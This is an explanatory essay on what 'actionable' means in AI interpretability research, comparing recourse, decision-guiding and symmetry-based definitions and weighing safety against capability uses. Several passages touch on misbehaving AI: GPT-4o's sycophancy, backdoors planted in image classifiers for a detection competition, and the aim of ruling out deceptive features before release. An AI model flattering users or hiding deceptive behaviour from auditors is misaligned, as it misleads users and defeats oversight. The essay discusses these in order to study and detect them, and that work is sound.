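# Actionability in interpretability research: what it means and why researchers disagree about it

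## What interpretability research produces and why its usefulness came into question

Interpretability research tries to explain how an AI model represents its inputs and produces its outputs. The field exists because engineers design the procedure that trains a model, but even they usually can't explain how the resulting model works. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it may widen as models grow.

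Since 2025, many people in interpretability research have asked for the field's findings to be "actionable". Roughly, a finding, explanation or method is actionable to the extent that someone can use it to make a decision or a change outside interpretability. Researchers disagree about what counts as use, whose use counts, and how long it is reasonable to wait for that use.

### Weights and activations

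A small neural network can label hotel reviews as positive or negative. It receives a review, such as "The room was not clean", as a list of numbers, x. A layer of the network multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a fixed rule, such as replacing negative results with zero. In symbols, the layer computes h = f(Wx + b), where W and b contain the weights, f is the fixed rule, and h is a new list of numbers, called the activations. A neuron is the part of the network that produces one entry of h. The next layer does the same to h, and the last layer produces a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.08 would mean that the review is almost certainly negative.

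Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every review, while the activations change with each one. Anyone who has the model's file can look up all of these numbers, but they have no labels to show which ones have to do with the word "not". A large language model poses the same problem with billions of weights. Outsiders can't look at the numbers in many of the leading models at all, because the companies keep the weights private.

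### What researchers make out of them

The most familiar product is the feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a share of the credit for the output. A crude version deletes one word of the hotel review at a time and reruns the network. If the score jumps from 0.08 to 0.85 when "not" is deleted, "not" mattered a great deal. Methods such as SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients divide the credit more carefully. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) links the rise of these methods to the arrival of large networks, when people wanted to know why a model had made a particular decision.

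Other researchers prefer to build a model that people can read from the start, rather than explain a network after the fact. A readable hotel classifier might give every word a fixed number of points ("clean" +2, "dirty" −3, "not" −0.5) and call a review positive if the total is above zero. Readable models have helped people catch serious mistakes. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. Those patients had done better only because doctors had treated them more aggressively, and a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have taken that treatment away. But a model simple enough to read can make mistakes of its own. The points system above gives "not clean" a total of +1.5 and wrongly calls the review positive. The points can also mislead people who read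 them. Lipton notes that the apparent link between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes facts such as old age.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. They might collect h for a thousand hotel reviews, mark which reviews mention the price, and train the probe to predict the mark from h. If the probe does well on new reviews, the activations contain information about price. But the network may not use this information to reach its verdict, because probes pick up correlations, as Sharkey and colleagues point out. This limitation matters much more to someone who wants an explanation than to someone who only wants a detector.

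Steering changes the activations. The simplest method subtracts the average h over negative reviews from the average over positive ones, which gives a direction, v. Adding αv to h, where α sets the strength, should push the hotel classifier toward "positive", and subtracting it should push the classifier toward "negative". In a language model that writes reviews, the same method can make the text more cheerful. People can do this while knowing very little about how the network uses v.

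Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a problem with neurons. On the usual account, which Sharkey and colleagues summarise, one neuron often reacts to several kinds of thing, so a single neuron in the hotel network might respond both to complaints about noise and to French place names. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations, h, as a sum, h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ. Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction (a "feature"), and each a is the strength of that feature in the review at hand. The SAE is trained to match h closely while using few features at once, so for any one review nearly all the a's are zero. The sum never matches h exactly. Researchers then look at the reviews that activate a feature and try to name it, for example "complaints about noise", but the name is a guess until somebody tests it. By mid-2024 researchers had run SAEs on models with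 billions of weights.

A circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers propose carries out one behaviour. In the hotel network, one component might respond to "not" and pass a signal to another, which reverses the effect of the next adjective. To check this, researchers switch the first component off, or replace its activations with those from a different review, and see whether the verdict on "not clean" changes as they predicted. In one much-cited success, researchers worked out that a small network had learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, which is not how a person would add.

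Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that explains a network's behaviour in terms of the computations inside it. It includes work on circuits and SAEs, and some work on probes and steering. Sharkey and colleagues describe its central activity, reverse engineering, as breaking a network into parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guesses.

Even if all of this worked perfectly on the hotel network, a hotel chain that uses the network might reasonably wonder what to do differently. If the network misreads negations, the chain could collect more reviews that contain the word "not" and retrain it without identifying a circuit.

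### How the complaint grew

At first the complaint was about terminology. Lipton observed that papers often called their models interpretable without saying what that meant. Some researchers wanted trust, while others wanted to find causes or check for fairness, and these aims can require quite different things. Lipton also distinguished transparency, where a person can follow how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, where a person gets a useful account afterwards but may not learn how the model works. People can offer only post-hoc explanations of their own decisions, so they are an odd example of interpretable decision-makers.

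A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that most evaluation of interpretability came down to "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed sorting evaluations by how close they come to real use. For the hotel network, the closest would test whether hotel managers fix more problems with the explanations than without them. A simpler one would ask volunteers to predict the network's verdict from the explanation. The simplest would involve no people and measure only a proxy for clarity, such as the length of the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought each had its place, provided that somebody had checked the simpler tests against the more realistic ones. They also said that some systems need no explanation, either because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that the system works.

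Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) made this criticism more bluntly, saying that the field "has strayed away from the needs of real problems". Rudin proposed using readable models wherever the stakes are high. In 2020, the philosopher Krishnan argued instead that people mostly want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that there may be other ways to get that. If the hotel chain worries that its network marks down reviews by non-native speakers, it can compare the network's error rates on their reviews with those on native speakers' reviews, without examining the network's internals. On this view, demanding interpretability can distract people from the problem they set out to solve.

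None of these authors had measured whether anyone used the research. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tried to do so in *From Insights to Actions* for natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle text. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers and surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability or analysis. Most citations to interpretability and analysis papers came from outside that subfield, and 60% of the respondents who worked on other topics said that it gave them research ideas. But respondents mostly thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without this work, not impossible, and 31% thought it unimportant for the engineering of large language models. The most influential papers from outside the subfield cited its findings but were not driven by them. People who worked on interpretability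 rated its effect on progress lower than people who didn't.

Citations are a weak measure of use. Mosbach and colleagues also advertised the survey partly through their own networks, so respondents may have viewed interpretability more favorably than the field as a whole. Even so, the study makes the complaint more precise. Other researchers read interpretability work and it changes how they think about models, but it seems to have had much less effect on how people build the most capable models.

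### The 2025 workshop and after

Mosbach was also one of the seven organisers of the Actionable Interpretability workshop, held on 19 July 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vancouver. In the workshop abstract, the organisers wrote that insights from the field "have rarely influenced real-world AI development". Their call for papers invited comparisons with ordinary techniques such as prompting and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), as well as papers that questioned whether actionability should be a goal at all. ICML's schedule lists a talk on using probes to detect high-stakes conversations and another by Byron Wallace titled "What (if anything) can interpretability do for healthcare?"

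In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, several of the organisers later reported that 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026). A single dissatisfied reviewer was enough to include a paper in the count, and reviewers may have had different ideas of what "actionable" meant. On the other hand, researchers who submitted to a workshop with that word in its name had presumably tried harder than most to meet the standard. The figure probably reflects how unclear the standard was more than how much of the field is useful.

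One attendee later described the panel that ended the day. Someone asked how interpretability researchers could interest people in neighbouring fields, who often don't consider the work very useful. One panellist answered, not very seriously, that researchers didn't need to convince anybody, and that people who didn't believe in scientific understanding could go and add more GPUs (the chips that train AI models). The audience applauded, and then every panellist admitted that the matter was more nuanced.

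A few weeks later, Potts (2025) addressed common objections to the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts had a decent answer to the charge that interpretability never improves models. For example, the discovery of induction heads, components that help a language model pick up patterns from its prompt, led to better designs for a rival type of network. Potts found it much harder to defend interpretability's usefulness for safety and had no success story to offer, despite calling the field a favourite research area. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, circuits played no part in this.

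In early December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described how one of the best-known teams in the field had shifted over the past year from reverse-engineering whole networks to working on safety problems where it could measure its progress. Two papers at ICML 2026 then used "actionable" in their titles with rather different meanings. Orgad and colleagues want to judge research by the decisions and interventions it makes possible, while *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) looks for mathematical conditions that designers can build into a model and test.

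A third paper at the same conference, *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026), blamed the field's weak foundations. Srinivas traces the problem to a 2023 workshop that asked specifically for applications and received surprisingly few. Srinivas and co-authors then surveyed papers at the main machine learning conferences and found that most of them proposed new methods, while very few dealt with applications, evaluation or definitions. If they are right, asking for more applications won't help much until researchers agree on what their methods are supposed to measure.

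The argument is still going on. For ICML's 2026 *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the programme to foster debate between the "pragmatic" and "ambitious" camps, and Barez and colleagues built their November 2026 survey around the question of whether understanding models makes them any safer. Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Someone who wants to judge whether a particular piece of work is actionable, whether it is the hotel network's "not" circuit or an SAE for a frontier model, has to answer at least these:

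1. What does "actionable" mean here, given that the definitions on offer can disagree about the same paper?
2. What is the work for, and who would act on it?
3. Which decision would come out differently, and how much better would it be?
4. Would something simpler, such as a better prompt or some extra training, have done as well?
5. If there was a gain, did the understanding produce it, or would the same intervention have worked without the explanation?
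6. If the researchers tested the work on a stand-in problem, does success there track success on the real one?
7. If nobody can use the work yet, what reason is there to think that somebody will?

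## Fix what "actionable" means: the competing definitions

People who disagree about whether interpretability is actionable often apply the word to different things. Researchers who study loan decisions use it for a change that an applicant can make, or for an explanation that points to such a change. Orgad and colleagues use it for research and the insights it produces. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* applies it to a definition of interpretability. The same finding can be actionable in one of these senses but not in another. Researchers also disagree about what work counts as interpretability, and this affects which successes the field can claim.

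### A change that somebody can make

The oldest of these uses comes from research on algorithmic recourse, which studies what people can do after a model makes an unfavourable decision about them. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering "actionable" input variables. Income is actionable, unlike age. Whether someone has a PhD is actionable in only one direction, from no to yes.

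Their method searches for the lowest-cost change that would get a person approved. Let x be the facts about the person, f the model, and A(x) the set of changes open to that person. The method minimises cost(a; x) over changes a, subject to f(x + a) = "approve" and a ∈ A(x). If no such change exists, the search proves that the person has no recourse. Otherwise, the lender could send the applicant a list of changes that would reverse the decision, which Ustun and colleagues call a flipset.

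Suppose a bank gives each applicant a score:

score = 2 × income (in tens of thousands of dollars) + years in current job − 3 × open debts

The bank approves the loan if the score is at least 10. An applicant who earns $40,000, has been in the same job for two years and has one open debt gets 8 points for income and 2 for time in the job, and loses 3 for the debt. The total is 7, so the bank refuses. Income contributes the most, so an explanation that ranks the inputs by the size of their contributions would put it first. But to reach 10 through income alone, the applicant would have to earn $55,000. Reaching it through time in the job alone would take three more years. Paying off the debt would add three points and bring the score to exactly 10. If the applicant can afford to do that, "pay off the debt" is the actionable explanation.

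The ranking correctly describes where the score came from, but it doesn't show the applicant how to change the score. Ustun and colleagues state that the changes in a flipset are not the main reasons for the decision and aren't meant to show how the model works. So an explanation can be fully actionable in the recourse sense even if the applicant learns almost nothing about the model from it.

This matters in practice because US law requires lenders to give people the "principal reasons" for refusing them credit, and many lenders pick those reasons with attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) tested how useful such reasons are on three public lending datasets. On one dataset of 5,842 people, they trained a simple model that adds up weighted inputs, much like the points rule above. They then checked whether changing any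 one of the four top-ranked features alone could get a refused applicant approved. For 77% of the SHAP explanations and 93% of the LIME explanations, none of these changes could lead to approval.

Those figures make the methods look somewhat worse than they are. About 37% of the refused applicants had to change at least two things at once, and another 22% could not get approval through any feasible change, so no list of single features could have helped them. Among the 41% who could get approval with a single change, SHAP listed a useful feature for a little over half and LIME for fewer than a fifth, which is still poor. Removing features that nobody can change, such as age, only raised the share of all refused applicants whose SHAP list included a useful feature from 23% to 30%.

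A feasible change that alters the outcome may still be unreasonable. Using a more complex model and another of the datasets, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant earning $4,100 a month who could get a loan by changing income alone, but only by earning at least $581 less.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) identifies a deeper problem. Many methods find the nearest counterfactual, meaning the most similar set of facts that the model would have approved, and advise the person to match it. This advice describes the result a person needs but not the actions that would produce it. In the paper's example, an applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000, and the model approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance is at least $225,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose that people save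 30% of their salary. Then the applicant needs a raise of only $10,000, not $25,000, because the raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, and $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000.

Side effects can also make advice fail. If the applicant in the first example reaches $55,000 by moving to another employer, the years in the current job fall to zero and the new score is 11 + 0 − 3 = 8, so the bank refuses again. Karimi and colleagues therefore treat an action as an intervention in the world, work out its knock-on effects, and then check what the model would decide. This requires knowing how salary affects savings or how a change of job affects tenure, which nobody can learn from the model alone.

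What is feasible also varies between people. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar et al., 2026) distinguishes hard constraints, which specify the features a particular person can change, from soft constraints, which describe how difficult each change would be for that person. An applicant with no spare money can't pay off the debt, so advice that helps one person can be useless to another with the same score. Adding hard constraints to the paper's method could make its recommendations much less likely to overturn the decision. The constraints also revealed differences between social groups in how difficult recourse was, which an assessment can miss if it treats everybody as equally able to act.

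The recourse definition covers only some of the useful things a refused applicant might do with an explanation. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises the recourse literature for usually starting after somebody has fixed the target, such as credit or admission. The applicant might prefer to challenge the three-point penalty for debts. Or an explanation might reveal that the bank uses marital status, which would give the applicant grounds for a complaint even if nothing they could change would reverse the decision.

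### A decision that nobody would have made otherwise

In research on recourse, the model stays fixed and the person has to change. Many people who might use interpretability research can change the model instead, or decide not to use it. Orgad and colleagues wanted a definition that includes them. They call work "interpretability-oriented" if it aims to explain or analyse an AI model, and actionable if it also produces insights that "inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives". An insight can be a finding, an explanation of a mechanism, or a method that clarifies behaviour. An action is a decision that a human makes in response to the insight and that "would not have been taken otherwise".

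Using one SAE to design a better SAE therefore doesn't count as actionable unless somebody uses the better one for something else. Almost any other goal counts, whether the person acting is a developer, a doctor or a policymaker.

Because usefulness comes in degrees, they add two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action. It ranges from papers that suggest nothing, or only that the results "could inform safety research", to exact instructions with the details needed to carry them out. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action does some good outside interpretability. Suppose researchers find a circuit for "not" in the hotel-review network from the previous section. If they write that it may help with robustness, the work is low on both scales. If they advise the hotel chain to add 2,000 reviews in which "not" comes long before the adjective and to retrain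 the network, the work is much more concrete, but it stays low on validation until somebody retrains the network and counts its mistakes.

Orgad and colleagues place some real papers on these scales:

- **Low on both:** a 2021 paper by Geva and co-workers, which describes certain layers of a language model as a memory that matches keys to stored values, and early work on finding circuits.
- **Concrete but barely validated:** proposals to examine scientific models before trusting their predictions, and proposals to improve how people train and deploy models.
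- **High on both:** methods for editing facts stored in a model, a study that used concepts from the chess program AlphaZero to teach human players, and Anthropic's analysis of internal activations during a safety audit of its model Claude.

The paper gives no example of work that is vague but well validated. This makes sense because it's hard to test an action nobody has specified, so the two scales aren't really independent. The placements are also rougher than they look. One cited study, about a circuit in the small language model GPT-2, appears as an example at both the bottom and the top, probably because of a citation mistake. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), a companion post to the paper, puts most existing work near the bottom of both scales but gives no count.

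Some of the editing methods at the top of the scales build on the key-value idea from the 2021 paper at the bottom. Orgad and colleagues allow for this, because the insight behind an action can come from earlier work. An insight can therefore be highly actionable even though the paper that introduced it scores close to zero. The 2021 paper now seems to meet their definition of actionable, since its insight went on to guide actions, but it stays at the bottom of the scales because it recommended nothing specific. A funder who scores papers would reward the people who built the editing methods, while a funder who scores insights would also credit the 2021 paper. Orgad and colleagues say that exploratory work is essential to the field, so they don't intend a low placement as a criticism.

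The clause about what would have happened otherwise is the hardest part of the definition to check. Suppose the hotel chain reads about the "not" circuit and collects more reviews with negations. If the staff had already noticed that the network misreads "not clean", they might well have done the same without reading about the circuit. Even the staff may not know whether they would have, so asking them afterwards produces a guess, as it did in Mosbach and colleagues' survey.

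The staff could find out more reliably by writing down their plan before they see the finding and comparing it with what they do afterwards. For decisions that come up often, such as whether to have a person reread a particular review, the chain could give the finding to some teams and withhold it from others. Neither method works for a single past decision. For example, Mamba, the rival type of network, drew on the discovery of induction heads. Its designers might have reached the same design by trial and error, but nobody can rerun those years to check.

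In their discussion of evaluation, Orgad and colleagues mostly replace this question with an easier one: does the method do better than simpler ones such as prompting or fine-tuning? That comparison shows what people could have achieved without the insight, but not what they would have done. If a simpler method would have worked just as well for the chain but nobody had thought of it, the circuit still changed the decision.

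Findings that confirm a plan cause another difficulty. Suppose a company examines a model's activations before release, finds nothing alarming, and releases the model on schedule. On a strict reading, the audit wasn't actionable, because the company would have made the same decision without it. That seems wrong if an alarming result would have stopped the release. To count such audits as actionable, people have to consider every result the audit could have produced, not just the actual one.

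The companion post gives a plainer definition without the clause, in which work is actionable if someone can take the finding and "do something useful with it". This is probably closer to what most people mean when they use the word casually. It is also much easier to satisfy, because the "not" circuit would qualify even if the chain could have learned the same thing by reading fifty misclassified reviews. Neither version defines exactly what the useful task is. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman proposes filling this gap with the formal definition of a decision problem.

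### A definition that designers can use

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues object instead to the existing definitions of interpretability. The first version of *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (January 2026) argues that these definitions are not actionable, because nobody can derive from them how to build an interpretable model. The revised version, prepared for an ICML 2026 workshop, adds that a good definition should also lead to tests. An engineer told only to make the hotel network understandable to people, for example, doesn't know what to change or how to tell when the job is done.

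Their solution is to define interpretability through symmetries, which are transformations that leave something the same. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), which develops methods from a similar set of symmetries, gives the example of replacing z with −z, which doesn't change the absolute value |z|. For Barbiero and colleagues, the transformations mostly involve moving between the model's terms and the user's. They propose that a model is interpretable for a particular user if it meets four conditions.

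**Inference equivariance** means that the user can correctly predict the model's outputs. The paper's example is a tiny model with two yes-or-no inputs. The user describes the inputs as whether something is a one and whether it is red, and the output as whether it is even.

| X₁ (is it a one?) | X₂ (is it red?) | Probability that Y = 1 (it is even) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

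Someone who studies this table might conclude that the model calls everything "even" unless it is a one. That rule is arithmetically wrong, but here it only matters whether the user can predict the model. For the input (0, 0), the user can translate the input into "not a one, not red" and apply the rule, which gives "even". Alternatively, the user can run the model, get Y = 1, and translate that into "even". The condition holds if both methods give the same answer for every possible input.

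The problem is having to check "every possible input." The table leaves out the red case, and the user can't be certain of the rule without checking it too. Each additional yes-or-no input doubles the number of rows. A 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white picture has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. A computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

**Information invariance** makes the check manageable. The model should reduce its input, X, to a much smaller summary, Z, so that once Z is known, X provides no further information about the output, Y (I(Y; X | Z) = 0). If the model in the table also outputs 0 for a red one, then colour never affects the output, and two rows are enough.

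**Concept-closure invariance** requires the model's variables to mean the same thing as the user's words. Translating "black" as "noir" meets this condition because both words pick out the same objects, but translating it as "un" does not. A decision tree that works on individual pixels fails the condition because people don't think about pictures one pixel at a time, even though anyone can follow the tree's steps.

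**Structural invariance** requires the model to combine its variables in a way that the user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues imagine a student who can only think in weighted sums and a researcher who can also handle nonlinear rules. The model computes XOR, so its output is likely to be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The student scores each pair of inputs as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, so the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0). But XOR needs low scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and high scores for the other two, so no choice of weights works. The researcher can solve this by adding a term that takes effect only when both inputs are 1. The model is therefore interpretable for the researcher but not for the student.

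These conditions lead to design rules. The hotel chain could build a concept bottleneck model, a network that first scores each review for named concepts, such as "complains about noise", and then computes the verdict from those scores alone with a simple sum. The first step satisfies the concept closure condition, and the second satisfies the structure condition.

The conditions also exclude many popular methods. Barbiero and colleagues disqualify feature attributions such as SHAP and LIME because they distribute credit over the original inputs and don't guarantee that a small, sufficient summary exists. They disqualify SAEs because the computation from the features to the final output can take any form. In the hotel network, someone could name every SAE feature correctly and still not know how the later layers turn "complains about noise" into a score of 0.08.

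Requiring I(Y; X | Z) = 0 is reasonable when people want to predict a model's output in every case. But someone who wants to know why one review got a low score may not need that, so failing this test doesn't make attributions useless. The recourse literature also shows that predictability doesn't guarantee recourse. Ustun and colleagues warn that even simple, transparent models can leave people without any. If the bank added a strict age limit to its points rule, every clerk could still predict its decisions perfectly, but some applicants would lose any chance of a loan.

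Barbiero and colleagues claim that actionability in roughly the older, recourse sense follows directly once users can intervene on an interpretable model and ask what would have happened otherwise. Karimi and colleagues' salary example suggests that this is true only if the model also captures how its inputs affect each other in the real world. For example, a points rule that everybody understands does not account for people losing their tenure when they change jobs.

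*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) raises two further objections. The first is that Barbiero and colleagues don't explain how breaking a symmetry leads to a concrete failure in existing methods, so an engineer who finds a violation may not know what will go wrong. The second is that researchers who favour structure that people find easy to interpret could overlook other structure that strongly affects what the model does. In practice, testing for structural invariance also requires knowing which kinds of rules a given user can reason about, and Barbiero and colleagues assume that this is known. Until someone measures it for real users, designers can apply the definition more easily than auditors can.

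### Whether anybody has to understand anything

Orgad and colleagues count any work that aims to explain or analyse a model as interpretability. Some researchers who also want practical results define the field more narrowly, including a technique only if it relies on a human's understanding of the model's internal computation. They exclude reading the reasoning a language model writes before its answer, because this doesn't involve the internal computation. They also exclude training a probe and using it purely as a classifier, because nobody has to understand the activations to do that.

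The narrower boundary changes which results count as successes for interpretability, though it doesn't define "actionable". The probes for high-stakes conversations from the 2025 workshop are an example. If the people who run such a probe only look at its alarms, its success counts in favour of interpretability on the broad view but ordinary machine learning on the narrow one. Orgad and colleagues' examples of useful work include methods that predict a model's errors from its activations, and some of these might not count as interpretability on the narrow view.

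The main argument for the narrow boundary is that it stops people from crediting interpretability for what ordinary machine learning achieved. Training a classifier on labelled examples doesn't show that understanding a model is useful, even when the examples are activations. But the boundary can be unstable because it depends on how people use a tool. A probe for price in the hotel network is outside the field while it sorts reviews automatically, but inside it when a researcher uses the probe to work out where the network stores information about price and acts on the answer. This distinction matters to someone deciding whether to fund more research into how models work, though not to a company that simply wants fewer mistakes.

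To see how far the verdicts can differ, suppose the bank replaces its points rule with a neural network. Researchers train a probe on the network's activations to flag applications in which somebody has probably mistyped the income. The bank sends the flagged applications to a clerk, and the share of wrong decisions falls from 4% to 2%.

| Definition | What it applies to | Verdict on the probe | What would change the verdict |
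|---|---|---|---|
| Recourse (Ustun and colleagues; Karimi and colleagues) | A change, or an explanation that recommends one | Not actionable: a refused applicant learns nothing about what to change | A letter telling the applicant that closing one debt would lead to approval |
| Insights that guide decisions (Orgad and colleagues) | A piece of work and its insights | Actionable, and high on both scales, if the bank would not have checked these applications anyway | Evidence that the bank was already about to have a clerk check the same applications |
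| Symmetries (Barbiero and colleagues) | A definition of interpretability | The question doesn't apply to the probe, and adding the probe does not make the network interpretable | Nothing about the probe; the bank would have to rebuild the network around concepts and rules that the clerk can follow |
| Narrow boundary of the field | Nothing directly: it settles what counts as interpretability | Outside interpretability, however many mistakes the clerk catches | Researchers use the probe to learn how the network handles income, and the bank acts on what they learn |

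## Name the purpose and the person who will act

Whether a finding is useful depends on who would use it and for what. The probe that flags mistyped incomes helps the bank's clerk but not a refused applicant. Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to name their audience, and they list five audiences with an example of what each might do. The last column of the table below applies their list to the bank, which now uses a neural network to score loan applications.

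| Who acts | What they might do | What they need | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Choose training data; strengthen or remove a behaviour | Analysis of individual training examples; methods for changing behaviour | A list of old applications whose wrong labels misled the network |
| Engineers who deploy a model | Fix failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors | The reason the network keeps refusing people who are paid weekly |
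| Domain experts and practitioners | Check the model's reasoning; change how they work | Explanations in the terms of their field | Whether a refusal came from debts or from something a loan officer would ignore |
| End users | Trust or override an output; change what they do | A plain reason; controls for steering the model | A letter that names a change the applicant could make |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce rules | A summary of the whole system | How refusals differ between groups of applicants, and why |

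One explanation rarely suits all of these people. A radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, not which pixels mattered. Explanations often don't serve developers well either. Orgad and colleagues complain that current methods for finding circuits produce statements like "layers 7 and 9 interact together", which don't help anyone work out what to fix.

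The table leaves out why people want to act. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) sorts the research goals of a university lab by motive. In the adversarial view, interpretability is a lie detector that catches a model whose output differs from what it represents internally. The empowerment view is about whether people will still understand the world once AI does much of the thinking. The scientific view is about what thinking is. Bau considers empowerment the most important and says the field does too little work on it.

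Been Kim, who gave the opening talk at the 2025 workshop, divides the field by the direction in which knowledge moves. Kim uses "interpretability" for bringing what machines know to people, and "controllability" for the reverse, bringing the machine's representations closer to human understanding. By these definitions, much of the editing and steering that Orgad and colleagues count among the field's most practical results is controllability, and it can succeed without anyone learning anything from the model.

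### Reducing risk from advanced AI

A company's safety team might use interpretability to help decide whether to release a model. How well a method has to work depends on whether the team is trying to find a problem or to show that there isn't one.

Finding a problem is easier. Orgad and colleagues describe a competition in which people used interpretability tools to look for backdoors, hidden triggers that the organisers had planted in image classifiers. The detection rate was 49%, significantly better than with attribution methods that rely on existing datasets. That could help a team looking for backdoors, but a team that found no backdoors couldn't conclude that the model had none.

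Showing that a model is safe may require an almost complete explanation of it. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue, one participant said the explanation would have to account for about 99% of a large model's performance. Researchers can measure this by replacing part of a model with a program that does only what their explanation predicts, then checking how much of the performance remains. A score of zero means the model performs only as well as it does when they replace the part's output with its average. On this scale, the small model GPT-2 already gets most of the way to GPT-4, because basic abilities such as grammar account for so much of the score. An explanation that captured 90% of GPT-4's performance might therefore cover only abilities that raise no safety concerns. The participant roughly calculated that capturing anything less than 98% would reduce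 GPT-4's performance to the level of GPT-3.5.

Another participant doubted that the requirement was so high, because larger models may differ from smaller ones mainly in a few crucial places, and researchers could concentrate on those. But even this participant thought that listing every feature of a model, to rule out a deceptive one, would require explaining something like 99.9% of the model. The best result they discussed explained 77% of what a single component of GPT-2 does, or 30–40% with a more specific explanation. All these numbers are rough, but they show that a method can be good enough to find some problems and still be far from certifying a model.

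The more sceptical participant accepted research that either showed growing usefulness on some task or came with a clear argument for why it would eventually be useful, and worried about work that had neither. If their livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave, and would invest in interpretability for when such tests start to fail.

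### Improving models

Developers who want a better model can use a simpler standard. The model should do better than it would with ordinary methods such as prompting or fine-tuning, without getting worse at anything else. Orgad and colleagues add that the improvement should carry over to other models and settings. They also want the explanation to identify the right components, but a developer may not care about this if the model improves anyway.

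One of their examples comes from robot learning. Agia and co-workers used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example helped or harmed a model, to find demonstrations that made a robot perform worse. They matched or beat the best existing results with 33% of the original training data. Potts gives an older example from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus developed a new attribution method and used it to find a state-of-the-art image classifier.

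Potts also credits interpretability with better ways of representing each word's position in a text, which helped make very long prompts possible for language models. This relies on a generous definition, since Potts calls the work interpretability "in a broad sense" and elsewhere includes informal analysis based on intuition and trial and error. If all careful study of a network counts, it is hard to think of an important improvement that interpretability didn't contribute to, and a funder learns little about which kind of research to support.

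### Whether better performance is a success or a cost

Potts and Orgad et al. both count the discovery of induction heads as a success because it led to better network designs. Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, cites the same discovery as evidence that interpretability may do harm. They agree about what happened, but Segerie's purpose is to reduce the risk from advanced AI, and faster progress leaves less time to make it safe.

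Segerie's best argument is that people who want more capable models can put a published insight to use sooner than people who want safer models, because only the first group has clear measures of progress, such as speed and benchmark scores. Segerie's example is the logit lens, a way of reading a model's provisional answer from its middle layers. Segerie writes that its concrete application was making models run faster, not detecting deception. The example is weaker than it looks, because the paper on faster models doesn't cite the logit lens, and its very similar method may have been developed independently.

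Some people think researchers should stop publishing certain results. Segerie quotes Nate Soares, who encourages interpretability researchers to keep their work closed if it could significantly advance what AI can do. He concedes that sharing insights could in principle improve humanity's chances even while speeding up AI, but doubts that it does in practice.

Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers regard safety as the only goal that matters, but they count both safety and performance. Their only stated reason is that their framework centres on human users, though their examples suggest a fuller argument. They point out that models still hallucinate, show bias and break on unusual inputs, and that making models larger hasn't removed these failures. If a model hallucinates less, it performs better and a doctor who relies on it is safer, so anyone who counted only safety would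 have to decide which part of that improvement to count.

Potts goes further and advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety", mostly for strategic reasons. Potts wants fewer dismissive reactions and more talented colleagues, and thinks concrete improvements to models would help attract them. Even somebody who cares only about safety could agree, if a larger and more respected field would eventually produce better safety tools. Segerie would probably disagree, because he thought too many new safety researchers were already choosing interpretability. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at one AI safety training programme were about interpretability, and Segerie thought many of the people doing them could have reduced risk more by working on something else.

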